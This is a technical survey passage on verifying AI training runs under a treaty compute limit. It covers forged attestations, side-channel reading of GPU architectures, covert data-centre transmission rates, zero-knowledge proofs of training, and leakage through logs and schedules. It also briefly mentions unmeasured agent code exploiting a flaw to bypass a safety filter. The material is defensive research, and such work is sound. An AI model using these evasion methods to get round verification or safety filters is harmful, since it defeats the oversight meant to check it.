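Chuang and colleagues demonstrated both kinds of attack. On the AMD machine, they extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, which is a leak. On the Intel machine, they obtained the key used to certify all its attestations, which let them sign a report for any program on any computer, without an enclave. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and ran GPU jobs without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks.

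A prover with such a key could run a program that always prints "pass" and attest that it was the agreed predicate. Taking more samples wouldn't help, because the same compromised machine would check them all.

Forged attestations can also leak secrets when the prover doesn't own the machine. The prover sends the key that decrypts its records only after checking the machine's attestation. If the host can forge the attestation, the prover sends the key to an unprotected computer.

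As one remedy, Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from listed processors in physically secure places. The list would be short for an evaluation environment of a few racks. But the secure place would still need guards from both sides, which removes much of the reason for using an enclave. Occasional inspections wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could install the interposer, extract the key and remove the device between inspections.

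Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaty hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because no hardware is completely tamper-proof. Interposers make tampering harder to detect, because the evidence has to come from continuous monitoring. Cankaya expects rival states not to trust chip companies to resist foreign governments, or even their own, and so doesn't let the system depend on a single manufacturer.

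### How far confidential GPUs scale

NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU with a widely available confidential mode, couldn't protect large jobs well. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it leaves GPU memory and NVLink unencrypted, so data passing between H100s have to take a slower, encrypted route through the main processor. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt both. In a 2026 post, NVIDIA says that its HGX B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. On a B300 server running a trained language model with 397 billion parameters, the confidential mode reduced output by 1.0–7.5%. The post gives no figures for training.

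The eight GPUs in a B300 server have roughly 2 terabytes of memory, too little for the replay in the previous section, which needs 6.5 terabytes. At the same speed per chip, eight GPUs would take about 3.4 hours instead of 13 minutes. A verifier could easily wait that long, so memory is the bigger obstacle. A model of up to about 100 billion parameters might barely fit.

Most of a larger model's weights could stay in the main processor's memory and be loaded onto the GPU in portions. This would slow the replay, because the weights would cross the encrypted link between processor and GPU, which NVIDIA names as one of the two main sources of overhead. It would also put more of the secrets on the memory bus that interposers can read. GPU memory sits in the same package as the chip, where an attacker can't simply insert a device.

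The alternative is to connect several eight-GPU groups over an ordinary network. Software can encrypt this traffic too, but its volume and timing could still reveal the model's depth. A confidential mode that covered a whole rack would remove some of this exposure. It would still depend on the CPUs, because a confidential GPU's attestation includes attestation of the CPUs.

### Reading an architecture from a GPU's emissions

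Older attacks on model architectures needed an attacker very close to the chip. Some required a malicious program on the same machine to watch the cache or the performance counters, and others tapped the memory bus. In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues inferred network architectures from a GPU's magnetic field (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*), but the sensor had to be within millimetres of the power cable.

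The range has since grown to several metres. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) inferred a neural network's architecture from the radio waves that a GPU emits while running it. Each layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which changes the strength of the signal. The researchers trained a model to recognise these changes and tested it on 260 new architectures across five types of consumer GPU. It identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings, such as the number of attention heads, with 94.0% accuracy.

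In tests on one of the GPUs, a concrete wall reduced the accuracy for settings only from 88.4% to 85.7%. Distance had a larger effect, with accuracy for layers falling from about 87% at five metres to 42% at seven. A preliminary experiment with a dish antenna worked from over ten metres. Accuracy for layers also depended on familiarity with the hardware, averaging 70.5% when the training data came from a different generation of GPU.

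These results cover single GPUs running trained networks, mostly much smaller than today's language models. Xiao and colleagues could see the pattern of layers in signals from Llama, but they didn't reconstruct its architecture and left models spread over several GPUs to future work. In a rack, the emissions of many chips overlap. But a large language model repeats almost the same layer more than a hundred times, and a replay repeats the same operations for minutes, so an attacker could average out many of the errors. It seems unsafe to assume that 28 bits would stay hidden from a receiver in the same room.

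Weights are far harder to extract. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered weights from the specialised units that do most of a modern GPU's matrix arithmetic. They held a probe over the exposed chip of a small embedded computer running a network of only two layers. They also detected emissions related to a language model's weights from a metre away, through glass. They assume that the attacker knows the network's inputs, which in a replay are the prover's secret training data.

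Power use can also reveal what type of job is running. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded it running 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished between training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't try to recover the models' architectures. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, so even a slow sensor can capture it.

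Some verifiers may want to install such sensors themselves. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) studies power measurements as a way to limit hidden work, since every operation uses energy. It explains that external sensors appeal to a verifier because their readings never pass through chips or software that the prover controls. This also means the prover can't filter the readings. Cankaya's design therefore lets the radio and sound sensors send the verifier only an alarm.

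### Signals that leave the building

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) surveys ways to stop signals from bypassing the network taps. It assumes that the prover owns the data centre and hides transmitters in it, and that the verifier installs the defences. Its rates are for deliberate transmission, so they are much higher than the rate at which a normal server would leak information by accident.

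| Path | Rate (bits per second) | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300,000 at close range, 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | ordinary memory chips |
| Sound in air | 800,000 at 0.7 m, 180,000 at 6 m | purpose-built ultrasonic device |
| Sound in steel | 17 million through 6.35 cm | ultrasonic device fixed to a clean, flat surface |
| Power line | 1,000 | software that varies the processor's load |
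| Power line | several million | hidden modem |
| Electrical signal in cooling water | several hundred thousand (estimate) | hidden transmitter |
| Magnetic field through a metal cage | 40 at 1.5 m | software that varies the processor's load |

The maximum rate of any such path follows from the Shannon–Hartley theorem,

C = B · log2(1 + S/N),

where B is the width of the frequency band and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The defender can weaken the signal with shielding or raise the noise with a jammer. To hold a band of one gigahertz to 1,000 bits per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, which engineers write as −62 decibels.

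MIRI's example design puts a metal enclosure with radio jammers and receivers around each group of eight racks. Gaps between the racks stop vibrations, and the cooling water falls through open air in a tank so sound can't travel along it. A glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills up from below.

Power cables are harder to protect, because a filter that lets the electricity through also lets low-frequency signals through. A typical commercial filter could let 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second leak through each of the 64 cables, or up to 4.3 million in total. These filters would probably also pass much of the signal that Gargiulo and Kulp used to identify jobs. MIRI proposes adding noise to the cables, which it expects to reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

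MIRI expects that all these defences together could achieve a limit of a few thousand bits per second. It estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections cost extra, and a random inspection that took ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. The estimate comes from a three-week research sprint, and MIRI expects the parties to want to attack a prototype before they trust the design.

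Like Cankaya, the survey also assumes a prover that has to stay hidden. A few thousand bits per second would be of little use to such a prover, because ordinary training across sites needs far more bandwidth.

The design gives the prover much less protection from the verifier. Because the verifier generates the jamming noise, it can subtract that noise from its own recordings and clearly recover the servers' emissions, which stay hidden from everyone else. A prover worried about eavesdropping would have to add its own noise or ensure that the verifier's recordings never left the building.

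Network cables need separate protection, because a malicious tap could hide information in the timing or strength of the light signals it sends. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that removes this hidden information. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

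The verifier's own machine in the evaluation environment is a bigger threat, because it could be built to transmit the prover's records. Even the slower power-line method in the table could send the 28-bit architecture sketch in about 0.03 seconds. When the signal is this weak, the maximum rate is almost proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so lowering the limit from 1,000 bits per second to one bit per day would require weakening the signal by another factor of 86 million, to a ratio of about −141 decibels. MIRI reports that some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, but openings for air, power and fibre make this difficult to achieve for AI racks.

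The prover has the advantage of owning the building, so it can keep receivers well out of range and refuse to let the verifier's machine leave with its memory intact.

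## What zero-knowledge proofs of training still show

A zero-knowledge proof avoids most of these hardware problems. The prover computes it on its own machines and sends the verifier only a file, so no one else's machine holds the prover's records. The file is also safe in a precise sense, which cryptographers define using an imaginary program called a simulator.

### What the simulator has to know

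The simulator tries to fake everything the verifier would receive during a proof, without having the secret records. Let x be the statement, including its public inputs, and w the secret that makes it true. A proof system is zero-knowledge if for every efficient verifier program V there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every true statement x,

view of V(x, w) ≈ S(x).

The left side is everything the verifier V receives in a real proof, and ≈ means no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. So the verifier can't work out anything from the real proof that it couldn't also have worked out from a fake it made itself.

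A proof can be convincing even though a simulator can easily fake it, because the simulator has an advantage that a real prover lacks. Suppose the verifier asks one of two questions at random, and only someone who knows the secret can be ready for both. The simulator guesses the question, prepares an answer to that one, and starts again if it guessed wrong. A cheating prover can also guess, but it can't start again after a wrong guess. When the proof is a single file, the simulator usually gets its advantage by choosing the random setup values itself.

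The definition also limits what the messages can leak to the information the simulator needs as input. *TeleSparse* (2025) presents a method for proving that a neural network produced a certain output. The method saves work by leaving out the gates for weights that are zero, which shrinks the verification key, the public file that the verifier uses to check proofs for a given circuit. The paper's privacy theorem therefore has to give the simulator the share of weights that are zero. The paper describes this as very unlikely to harm privacy, but a company might want to keep that share secret if its training method relied on removing half the weights.

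For the 10^26 limit, x contains the limit, the claim that the run stayed below it, and any other numbers the parties made public. In ordinary systems, x also contains the circuit. The definition does not cover the act of proving, because V's view includes the content of the messages but not how long they took to arrive or what V could infer if they never arrived.

### One gradient step

In one training step of a simplified layer, the weights form an n × n matrix W and the batch is a matrix X with b rows. G is the gradient passed back from the next layer, and the learning rate η scales the update to W.

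| Part of the step | Hidden | Usually public |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the batch X and the weights W | their values | batch size b, width n |
| Compute the output XW, then do the same in every later layer | the outputs | number of layers and their dimensions |
| Round the results | the rounded values | number format |
| Compute the gradients XᵀG and GWᵀ | the gradients | nothing new |
| Update the weights to W − ηXᵀG | the new weights | learning rate η |
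| Repeat with the next batch | all later weights | number of steps |

The three matrix products take 3bn² multiplications, and a straightforward circuit has one gate per multiplication. The verifier needs the circuit to check the proof, so it can read off b, n and the number of layers. The circuit also reveals the number format, because these proofs calculate with whole numbers and the circuit has to reduce each product to the agreed precision. In a full language model, the circuit would also contain the attention heads and the activation function. The verifier would then know all 28 bits of the architecture sketch without seeing any weights.

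*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) gave the first formal definition of such proofs, in which the verifier receives the architecture, batch size, learning rate and number of steps together with the proof. Garg, Goel and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, which has almost no architecture to hide. Training on 262,144 records took about a second, and computing the proof took about 70 minutes. *zkDL* (2023) applied proofs of training to neural networks. It flattens all the layers and steps into one circuit and proves operations of similar size together. This saves time, but the layout still depends on how many operations of each size the training contains.

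Using a gate for every multiplication is impractical for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measure a circuit's size in constraints, the equations that the secret values must satisfy. By their estimate, fully checking one matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, for 2,048 tokens, would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints. They propose checking 4,605 random entries of most products instead, and fewer for attention, which reduces the total for the whole step, with all 126 layers, to 2.6 × 10^13. If 1% of a product's entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses them all with a probability of about 10^−20.

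An auditor who picks these entries by position needs to know the size of each matrix. The auditor can avoid learning the sizes by supplying only a random seed, which the private training specification turns into positions.

### What the length of a proof gives away

Even if the circuit stays secret, the length of the proof may depend on the circuit's size. How much this reveals varies between proof systems.

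| How the length grows | What the length reveals | Where the size may still show |
|---|---|---|
| in proportion to the number of records | the number of records | in the published training settings |
| with the logarithm of the circuit's size | the size, to within a factor of about two | in the verification key |
| not at all | nothing | in the setup and the verification key |
| not at all, because each proof absorbs the one before | nothing, not even the number of steps | in a published step count, or in earlier proofs that the verifier also receives |

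The first row describes Garg and colleagues' proofs, whose size grows with the number of records but not with the number of features per record. The proof for their test data was under 350 megabytes.

A proof's length reveals far less when it grows only logarithmically with the size of the network. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose proofs grow with log(nM) for a network of M matrices, each n × n. If each doubling of nM makes the proof longer by a fixed amount, the length shows only how many times nM has doubled. In the architecture sketch, depth times width ranges from 2^7 to 2^23. Assuming the number of matrices per layer is fixed, the proof can have 17 different lengths, so its length leaks at most 4.1 bits.

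Some systems produce proofs of constant length. Proofs in Groth16, which is widely used, are a few hundred bytes whatever they prove. But Groth16 needs a new setup for each circuit, and everyone who takes part in the setup has to know the circuit. Other systems use one setup file for many circuits. The file has to be long enough for the circuit being proved, and its usable lengths are usually powers of two. Halo2, the system behind *TeleSparse*, arranges a circuit as a table whose number of rows is also typically a power of two. A verifier who sees that the prover used 2^24 rows can infer that the circuit needs between 2^23 and 2^24 rows, unless the prover chose a larger table than necessary.

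In the *TeleSparse* measurements, the length of a proof is enough to tell two small image-recognition networks apart. With an existing tool based on Halo2, proofs were 85 kilobytes long for ResNet-20 and 100 kilobytes for MobileNetV1. Removing half the weights and narrowing the range of values inside the networks shortened the proofs to 59 and 70 kilobytes. The paper concludes that narrowing the range leaks nothing further, because the network still computes the same function. However, a narrower range also allows smaller lookup tables, so a verifier that can see the size of the tables may learn something about the range.

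The number of proofs can also reveal how many layers a network has. To save memory, the same researchers split a larger network, a vision transformer, into 24 parts, two per layer, with a separate proof for each part. Anyone who knows the method and counts the proofs can work out that the network has 12 layers.

### Proofs that absorb earlier proofs

Recursion prevents this kind of counting. The proof for each step also shows that the previous step's proof was valid, so the last proof covers the entire run. Abbaszadeh and colleagues published a system called Kaizen in 2024. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on trust between AI agents and blockchains, Kaizen used recursion to verify the training of deep neural networks with 1.63-megabyte proofs and a constant amount of work for the verifier.

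Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, apply the idea to training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise at every step. For each step, the prover shows that

- the batch came from the dataset it committed to,
- it scaled every example's gradient down to a public limit where necessary,
- the noise came from an agreed random seed,
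- the weight update was correct, and so was the previous proof.

The final proof is 3–4 kilobytes long and takes 2–5 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasted. An earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, puts the whole run into a single circuit. Its proofs grow in proportion to the number of training steps, so a verifier can estimate the number of steps from the proof's size.

The number of training steps can leak even when the proof has constant length. Many recursive systems give the verifier the step count as an input. The privacy guarantee can also reveal the count, because Abdolmaleki and colleagues add up the privacy loss from each step. The loss per step depends on the noise, the gradient limit and the share of the data in each batch. If these settings are public and give a loss of 0.001 per step, a total of 8 means that the run took 8,000 steps. The final epsilon follows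 from the total by a known formula, so publishing only epsilon would reveal about as much.

The prover also has to keep the earlier proofs secret. But in federated learning, one intended use of VeriDP, many participants train a shared model, and a coordinator checks each participant's proof before accepting an update. Because the coordinator must receive these proofs during training, it can count them.

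### Keeping the architecture secret

Recursion can hide how long the training took, but the circuit for a single step still describes the model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that many systems reveal the architecture even when they hide the weights. *TeleSparse* is one of them, and the paper justifies this by citing the trend towards open-source models. That justification doesn't apply to a government that wants to keep its architecture from a rival.

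*Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that hides the architecture of image-recognition networks. Earlier proofs for these networks revealed the number and order of the layers, the size of the filters and any connections that skip layers. In the new scheme, the prover commits to the architecture just as it commits to the weights. Because the circuit is now secret, a dishonest prover could choose one that accepts anything, so the prover must also prove that the hidden description is a valid architecture.

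Hiding the architecture adds a modest amount of proving time. Proving 64 runs of a network called VGG16 together took 30% longer than with the fastest existing scheme, which reveals the architecture. According to the survey, however, hiding an architecture usually makes the circuit more complex and rules out shortcuts designed for one particular network. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Guo and colleagues measured already trained networks of a well-understood type. Hiding the architecture of a large language model during training could require much more extra computation.

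Hiding the architecture has also been hard to combine with short proofs. Cong, Chow and colleagues wrote in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (2025) that no existing approach combined a hidden architecture with proofs of logarithmic size and a proving time proportional to the size of the computation. Their 2026 system describes a network by how its matrices connect, so the description grows with the number of matrices, not the number of weights. They expect it to work for networks with up to a billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has about 400 times as many.

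Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead check the proof with a public program that is identical for every model, whether it has ten million parameters or a trillion. The program takes the private training specification as another secret input, so the verifier can't learn the layout or dimensions of the layers from the program.

The verifier can still work out the number of layers, because the prover publishes six hashes per layer at every step. If the prover publishes 756 hashes, the model has 126 layers. To hide this, the prover could always publish 1,536 hashes, enough for the maximum of 256 layers that the sketch allows. At 32 bytes per hash, this would add about 25 kilobytes per step for the 126-layer model. But an auditor might then choose a layer that doesn't exist, and the prover would have to answer with a proof that looked like any other.

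The public running total of FLOP would be easier to hide. Its exact increase at each step depends on the architecture, but the prover could commit to the total instead of publishing it and prove only that it stays below 10^26.

### Rounding up the circuit

The prover can hide the exact size of its circuit by adding gates that do nothing. Suppose both sides expect the circuit to have between 2^35 and 2^44 gates, and the prover always rounds up to the next power of two. The padded circuit then has one of nine possible sizes, from 2^36 to 2^44 gates, so its size leaks at most log2 9, or about 3.2 bits. Padding doubles the proving work in the worst case, when the original circuit is just above a power of two.

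The table compares this with coarser rounding. The last column is based on the assumptions that circuits of every order of magnitude in the range are equally common and that proving time is proportional to the number of gates.

| Permitted sizes | Limit (bits) | Worst case for one proof | Total work compared with no padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| every power of two from 2^36 to 2^44 | 3.2 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
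| 2^38, 2^41 and 2^44 | 1.6 | 8 times | 2.4 times |
| only 2^44 | 0 | 512 times | 6.3 times |

If each constraint counts as one gate, the sampled check of one training step of Llama 3.1 405B is slightly too large for this range. Its 2.6 × 10^13 constraints would require adding a tenth size, 2^45, which would raise the limit to 3.3 bits. Padding to that size would add about 35% to the work.

Systems whose tables have a power-of-two number of rows already do some of this rounding, so the first option may add little overhead for them.

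Proving the same claim about a run again reveals no new circuit size. But different claims need different circuits, and the sizes of ten circuits could together leak up to 32 bits. The prover can avoid this by choosing one size for the run and padding all ten circuits to match.

*TeleSparse* suggests adding a random number of dummy gates. The extra work is proportional to the number added, and the paper does not specify how many would be enough. The advantage of rounding is a firm limit that both sides can calculate before the run begins.

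### How long the proof takes

A padded proof may still arrive sooner for a smaller model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that 1,024 GPUs can process about a billion constraints per second. At that speed, the sampled check of one step of Llama 3.1 405B takes a little over seven hours, and each layer adds about three and a half minutes. A verifier that knows the cluster's speed and the model's width could work out the number of layers from the delay between its challenge and the proof.

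Dummy gates hide this difference only if the computer spends as long on them as on real ones. Proving software often skips zeros, and a designer would naturally fill dummy gates with zeros. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson showed in 2020 that in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides payments with zero-knowledge proofs, the time needed to produce a proof depended on the secret amount of the payment. The proofs were sound and zero-knowledge, but the definition of zero-knowledge does not cover how long a proof takes to produce.

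The weights of a neural network can have a similar effect. In *TeleSparse*, proving an output of ResNet-20 took 564 seconds with all the weights and 304 seconds with three quarters of them removed. Memory use fell even more, from 120 gigabytes to 29, but a verifier outside the building wouldn't see that.

The prover can close this channel cheaply by holding each finished proof until an agreed time, as with the verdicts discussed earlier.

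### Rules that need an outside judge

Some rules pose a difficulty beyond size or time. Chiesa and colleagues prove their impossibility result with a scenario that resembles drug testing. The prover claims to know a secret molecule that passes every test in a laboratory. A cheating prover picks a molecule at random and sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if that molecule passed. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the laboratory about the same molecule, which requires knowing what the molecule is. A verifier that reliably rejects false claims must therefore sometimes learn the secret.

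The result holds even if the verifier can spend far longer checking the computation than it took to run. It also holds for a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn parts of a secret but can't recover a complete one. Adding a second prover to argue against the first, an approach known as debate, doesn't help either.

But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every check of this kind. A particular check may still have a private proof, especially if its test results are more predictable than the random ones in the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover the 10^26 limit, as mentioned earlier, or the rule in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design that a fixed, public classifier may flag at most a certain share of the training data. It does cover rules that depend on an expert's opinion of each document or on a laboratory experiment.

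With the signed answers mentioned earlier, an expert reads the documents and signs each judgement. The prover then shows the verifier that it holds enough favourable signatures, without revealing the documents. The expert still sees the documents, and both sides have to trust the expert to judge honestly and keep the signing key safe. If the judge is a language model, an enclave can run it and sign its answers, which can be trusted as long as nobody has extracted the enclave's keys.

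## Commitments, attestation logs and schedules

A prover can produce a proof or a verdict on request, but it has to publish its commitments during the run, because otherwise it could rewrite its records later. The verifier may collect these commitments for years. A salted hash hides the contents of a record, but the verifier can still see that the record exists, when its hash arrived and how many others came with it.

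### What outsiders learned from a public log

Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs, shows how much people can learn from records like these. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and site owners can use the logs to spot certificates that someone obtained falsely in their name. Google's Chrome browser has required logging for all new certificates since April 2018. Each entry is permanent and contains the site's name. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based systems, notes that Certificate Transparency has no way to sanitise entries.

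Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, found a certificate that revealed the television company Discovery's work on an app for Samsung devices eight months before the app was released. They also identified over 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security service and 34 apparent Google projects. One project had 674 names in the log and another had two, which may indicate how much Google was investing in each.

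Some observers react to new log entries within minutes. For *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018), Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues obtained certificates for eleven random names that they published nowhere else. The first lookup of each name came 73 seconds to about three minutes after it entered the log.

Observers can also use the log to guess further names. Scheitle and colleagues combined common labels from the log, such as "webmail", with known domains and tested 210.7 million combinations. They found 18.8 million names that existed, 17.7 million of which were missing from a large public list. By comparison, only 16 of the 101,000 labels that came with a popular hacking tool appeared in the log.

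*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to log private names by replacing the private part of each name with a commitment. Roberts and Levin think this would conceal most of what they found, but warn that timing could still leak information. Some sites obtain a new certificate for every user who registers, so the dates in the log show how fast those sites are growing. An observer could plot much the same growth by counting commitments.

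### Confirming a guess

Without a salt, an observer can find a short secret by hashing every possible value. Cankaya and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that one specialised chip can compute 200 trillion hashes per second. Such a chip could try all 268 million versions of the 28-bit architecture sketch in just over a microsecond. If the record also contained an unknown 32-bit random seed, the search would take about an hour and a half. With a 128-bit salt, trying every salt for one version would take about 5 × 10^16 years.

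Long records also need a salt if the observer can get a copy of them. A rival could hash a public dataset or an openly published model and look for the same hash among the prover's commitments. A match would prove that the prover used exactly that file, but the hashes would not match if the prover had changed even one byte.

Matching hashes leak information even to an observer who has no copy of the hashed data. If two runs commit to the same dataset hash, they used the same data. If a run's first checkpoint has the same hash as an older run's last checkpoint, the new model builds on the old one. If a run returns to an earlier checkpoint after a crash and replays the training exactly, some hashes repeat, which reveals the restart.

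A fresh salt for every commitment hides all these matches. But the verifier may need to know whether a new run continues an old one, since the two might then share a single 10^26 FLOP limit. With fresh salts, the verifier has to use up a check to find out.

Cankaya and colleagues don't use salts in their network taps, and rely instead on hashing too much text at once for a verifier to guess. A chatbot may send its answer one token at a time, inside a fixed template. A verifier could then hash the template with each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and use the resulting table to read every answer. Templates currently include unpredictable details, such as the time, that would prevent this, but future templates might omit them. One chip could test all plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month, so the researchers suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing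 about 100 packets together.

This works for ordinary text, but a long record isn't necessarily hard to guess. If a configuration file follows a known template and only the 28 bits of the sketch are unknown, its hash is as easy to match as before, however many packets the file fills. Such records still need a salt, and the prover has to contribute to it, because otherwise the verifier could build its tap to use salts it already knows.

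### Counting checkpoints and leaves

If the prover commits to a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 1,000 commitments mean the run took a million steps. The time between commitments shows how long each step takes. If the interval grows from 50 minutes to an hour, the prover may have switched to longer sequences or lost some of its chips.

A hash has the same length whatever the size of the file, but provers often commit to large files with a hash tree, which can reveal the size. The prover splits the file into blocks, hashes each one, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. It can later open one block without showing the others, using a proof that contains one hash per level of the tree, so the proof's length indicates roughly how many blocks the file has.

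A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B has 810 gigabytes of weights, which make 810,000 one-megabyte blocks and a tree with 20 levels. Anyone who sees a proof with 20 hashes can infer that the tree has between 524,289 and 1,048,576 leaves. At 16 bits per parameter, the model has between 262 and 524 billion parameters.

The prover can hide this by padding every tree to 24 levels, which adds only 128 bytes to each proof. But about 95% of the leaves would then be empty, so a verifier that picks leaves by number would need about 6,200 challenges to reach 300 real blocks. The evaluation environment could avoid this by deriving the positions of real blocks from the verifier's random seed, much as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do with matrix entries.

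### What many attestation reports show

An attestation report needs enough detail to show that the right program ran on genuine, up-to-date hardware. A report from AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, normally contains an identifier unique to the chip, the versions of its firmware and microcode, and a hash of the code at launch, called the measurement. It also has a field that the software can fill with the verifier's random challenge or a hash of the result.

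| Field | What one report shows | What many reports show |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | which chip signed | how many chips there are, and when the owner replaces them |
| Firmware version | whether the chip has the latest security fixes | how quickly the owner installs updates, and which machines remain vulnerable |
| Code measurement | whether the agreed program ran | when the software changes, and how many versions are in use |
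| Hash of the input and result | which result the report belongs to | which inputs and results recur, if the hash has no salt |

The verifier can estimate how many chips there are from the reports of only some of them. Suppose it receives reports from a random 500 chips in January and a random 500 in February, and 25 chips appear in both months. The fleet then has about 500 × 500 / 25 = 10,000 chips, give or take 20%. This matters most if the training cluster itself produces the reports, and little if they come from a three-rack evaluation environment.

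The prover could withhold device identities by using group signatures, as Intel's older attestation scheme did. These prove that a genuine chip signed, without showing which one. But then the verifier can't check that the chip is on a list of those kept in guarded buildings, which was one of the remedies for forged attestations.

Code measurements are sensitive to any change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attested that an AI agent had run its answers through a public safety filter. When they changed one line of the filter's code, the measurement changed in all ten trials. An observer can't tell from the measurement alone whether a change was a minor fix or a new training method, but does learn the date of the change.

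Jin and colleagues' system keeps the agent private by measuring only the filter and the public program around it, then loading the agent afterwards. The developer can then update the agent without changing the measurement. A prover could also leave its training code unmeasured and load it later, but the verifier would no longer know when that code changed. The researchers also warn that unmeasured code might exploit a flaw in the measured program to bypass the filter.

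The reports contain an unsalted hash of the user's question and the agent's answer, which is harmless when both are already known. In training verification, however, the result might be only "pass" or "fail". If the input were public, anyone with the report could learn the result by hashing the input with each possibility and checking which hash matches.

Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, point out that a hash provides "binding, not secrecy of a publicly exported digest." They designed signed receipts for services that forward users' requests to AI companies. The receipts keep the text of requests and answers private but show which companies the service tried, how many tokens the request used, the expected price and the length of the answer.

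### Starts, interruptions and release plans

Large training runs stop often. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's figures for Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. That is about one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, so at the same rate a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour. An observer who sees the restarts can therefore estimate the number of chips and, using the length of the run, the total compute. The statistical error from counting 419 interruptions is only about 5%, but interruption rates probably differ between clusters by much more than that.

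A long gap in the records may mean that a run has failed. A large run that ends on schedule and is followed by many short jobs may mean that the company is preparing the model for release. A request for a check can be an even clearer sign. One of Cankaya's example treaty rules would require every model to be approved before deployment, even for internal use. A rival that learns of such a request could bring forward its own release.

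Releasing commitments in batches makes these dates less precise. The table shows how much a run's start date can reveal to an observer who knows only the year.

| Commitments released | Limit on what the start date reveals (bits) | Longest delay before the verifier sees a new run |
|---|---|---|
| every hour | 13.1 | 1 hour |
| every day | 8.5 | 1 day |
| every week | 5.7 | 1 week |
| every quarter | 2 | 3 months |

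With quarterly batches, a two-month run could be over before the verifier knew it had begun.

A fixed schedule with dummy commitments can hide the start date completely. The prover publishes one salted hash every hour, all year, and commits to an empty record whenever it has no checkpoint to report. But this gives the verifier no warning of a new run. If the prover trains for four months of the year, two thirds of random challenges will select dummies, so the verifier needs three times as many challenges to examine the same number of checkpoints. The verifier would also need compute accounting to show that the chips were idle when the record was empty.

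Checks can also follow a fixed schedule. If every prover is checked on the first of each month, the date reveals nothing about a release, but a finished model may have to wait up to a month for approval.

Hiding interruptions from the verifier has another drawback, because a prover can fake them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the point at which a chatbot's answer breaks off could carry 13 bits. At normal failure rates, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send about 1,000 bits a day this way. They suggest screening the hashed data for suspicious failure rates. The evaluation environment could do this without showing the verifier each interruption.

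### Hashes without labels or timestamps

In the network-tap design by Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers a fixed-size group of packets, regardless of where files begin and end. The verifier therefore can't tell whether a hash covers part of a checkpoint, a training document or a software update. The grouping also hides many repeats. If the prover sends the same file twice and each hash covers 100 packets, the hashes match only if both copies start at the same position in their groups, which would happen by chance about one time in 100.

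Larger groups of packets mean fewer hashes to store but more work to re-run for each challenge. With one hash per packet, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving customers could produce up to 200 petabytes of hashes a year. With one hash per month, the verifier would store almost nothing, but a single challenge would require re-running a month of work. Cankaya lists the right group size as an open question.

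The taps don't send timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide information in the last digits. A timestamp precise to a nanosecond that the prover could check only to the millisecond would have room for about 20 hidden bits. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives. The prover's gateway blurs the timing first, so the arrival times don't show exactly when the traffic passed, and the verifier can't match traffic precisely with other evidence, such as a rise in the building's power use.

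Changing the timing doesn't hide the amount of traffic. An 810-gigabyte checkpoint sent over a tapped cable in 1,500-byte packets produces about 5.4 million hashes, one for every 100 packets. The prover could send filler packets to keep the total traffic constant, but random-looking filler could carry the results of undeclared training out of the building. To prevent this, the filler would have to come from numbers that neither side controls. Cankaya and colleagues already generate such numbers for packet headers. Each side's device commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the system combines them.

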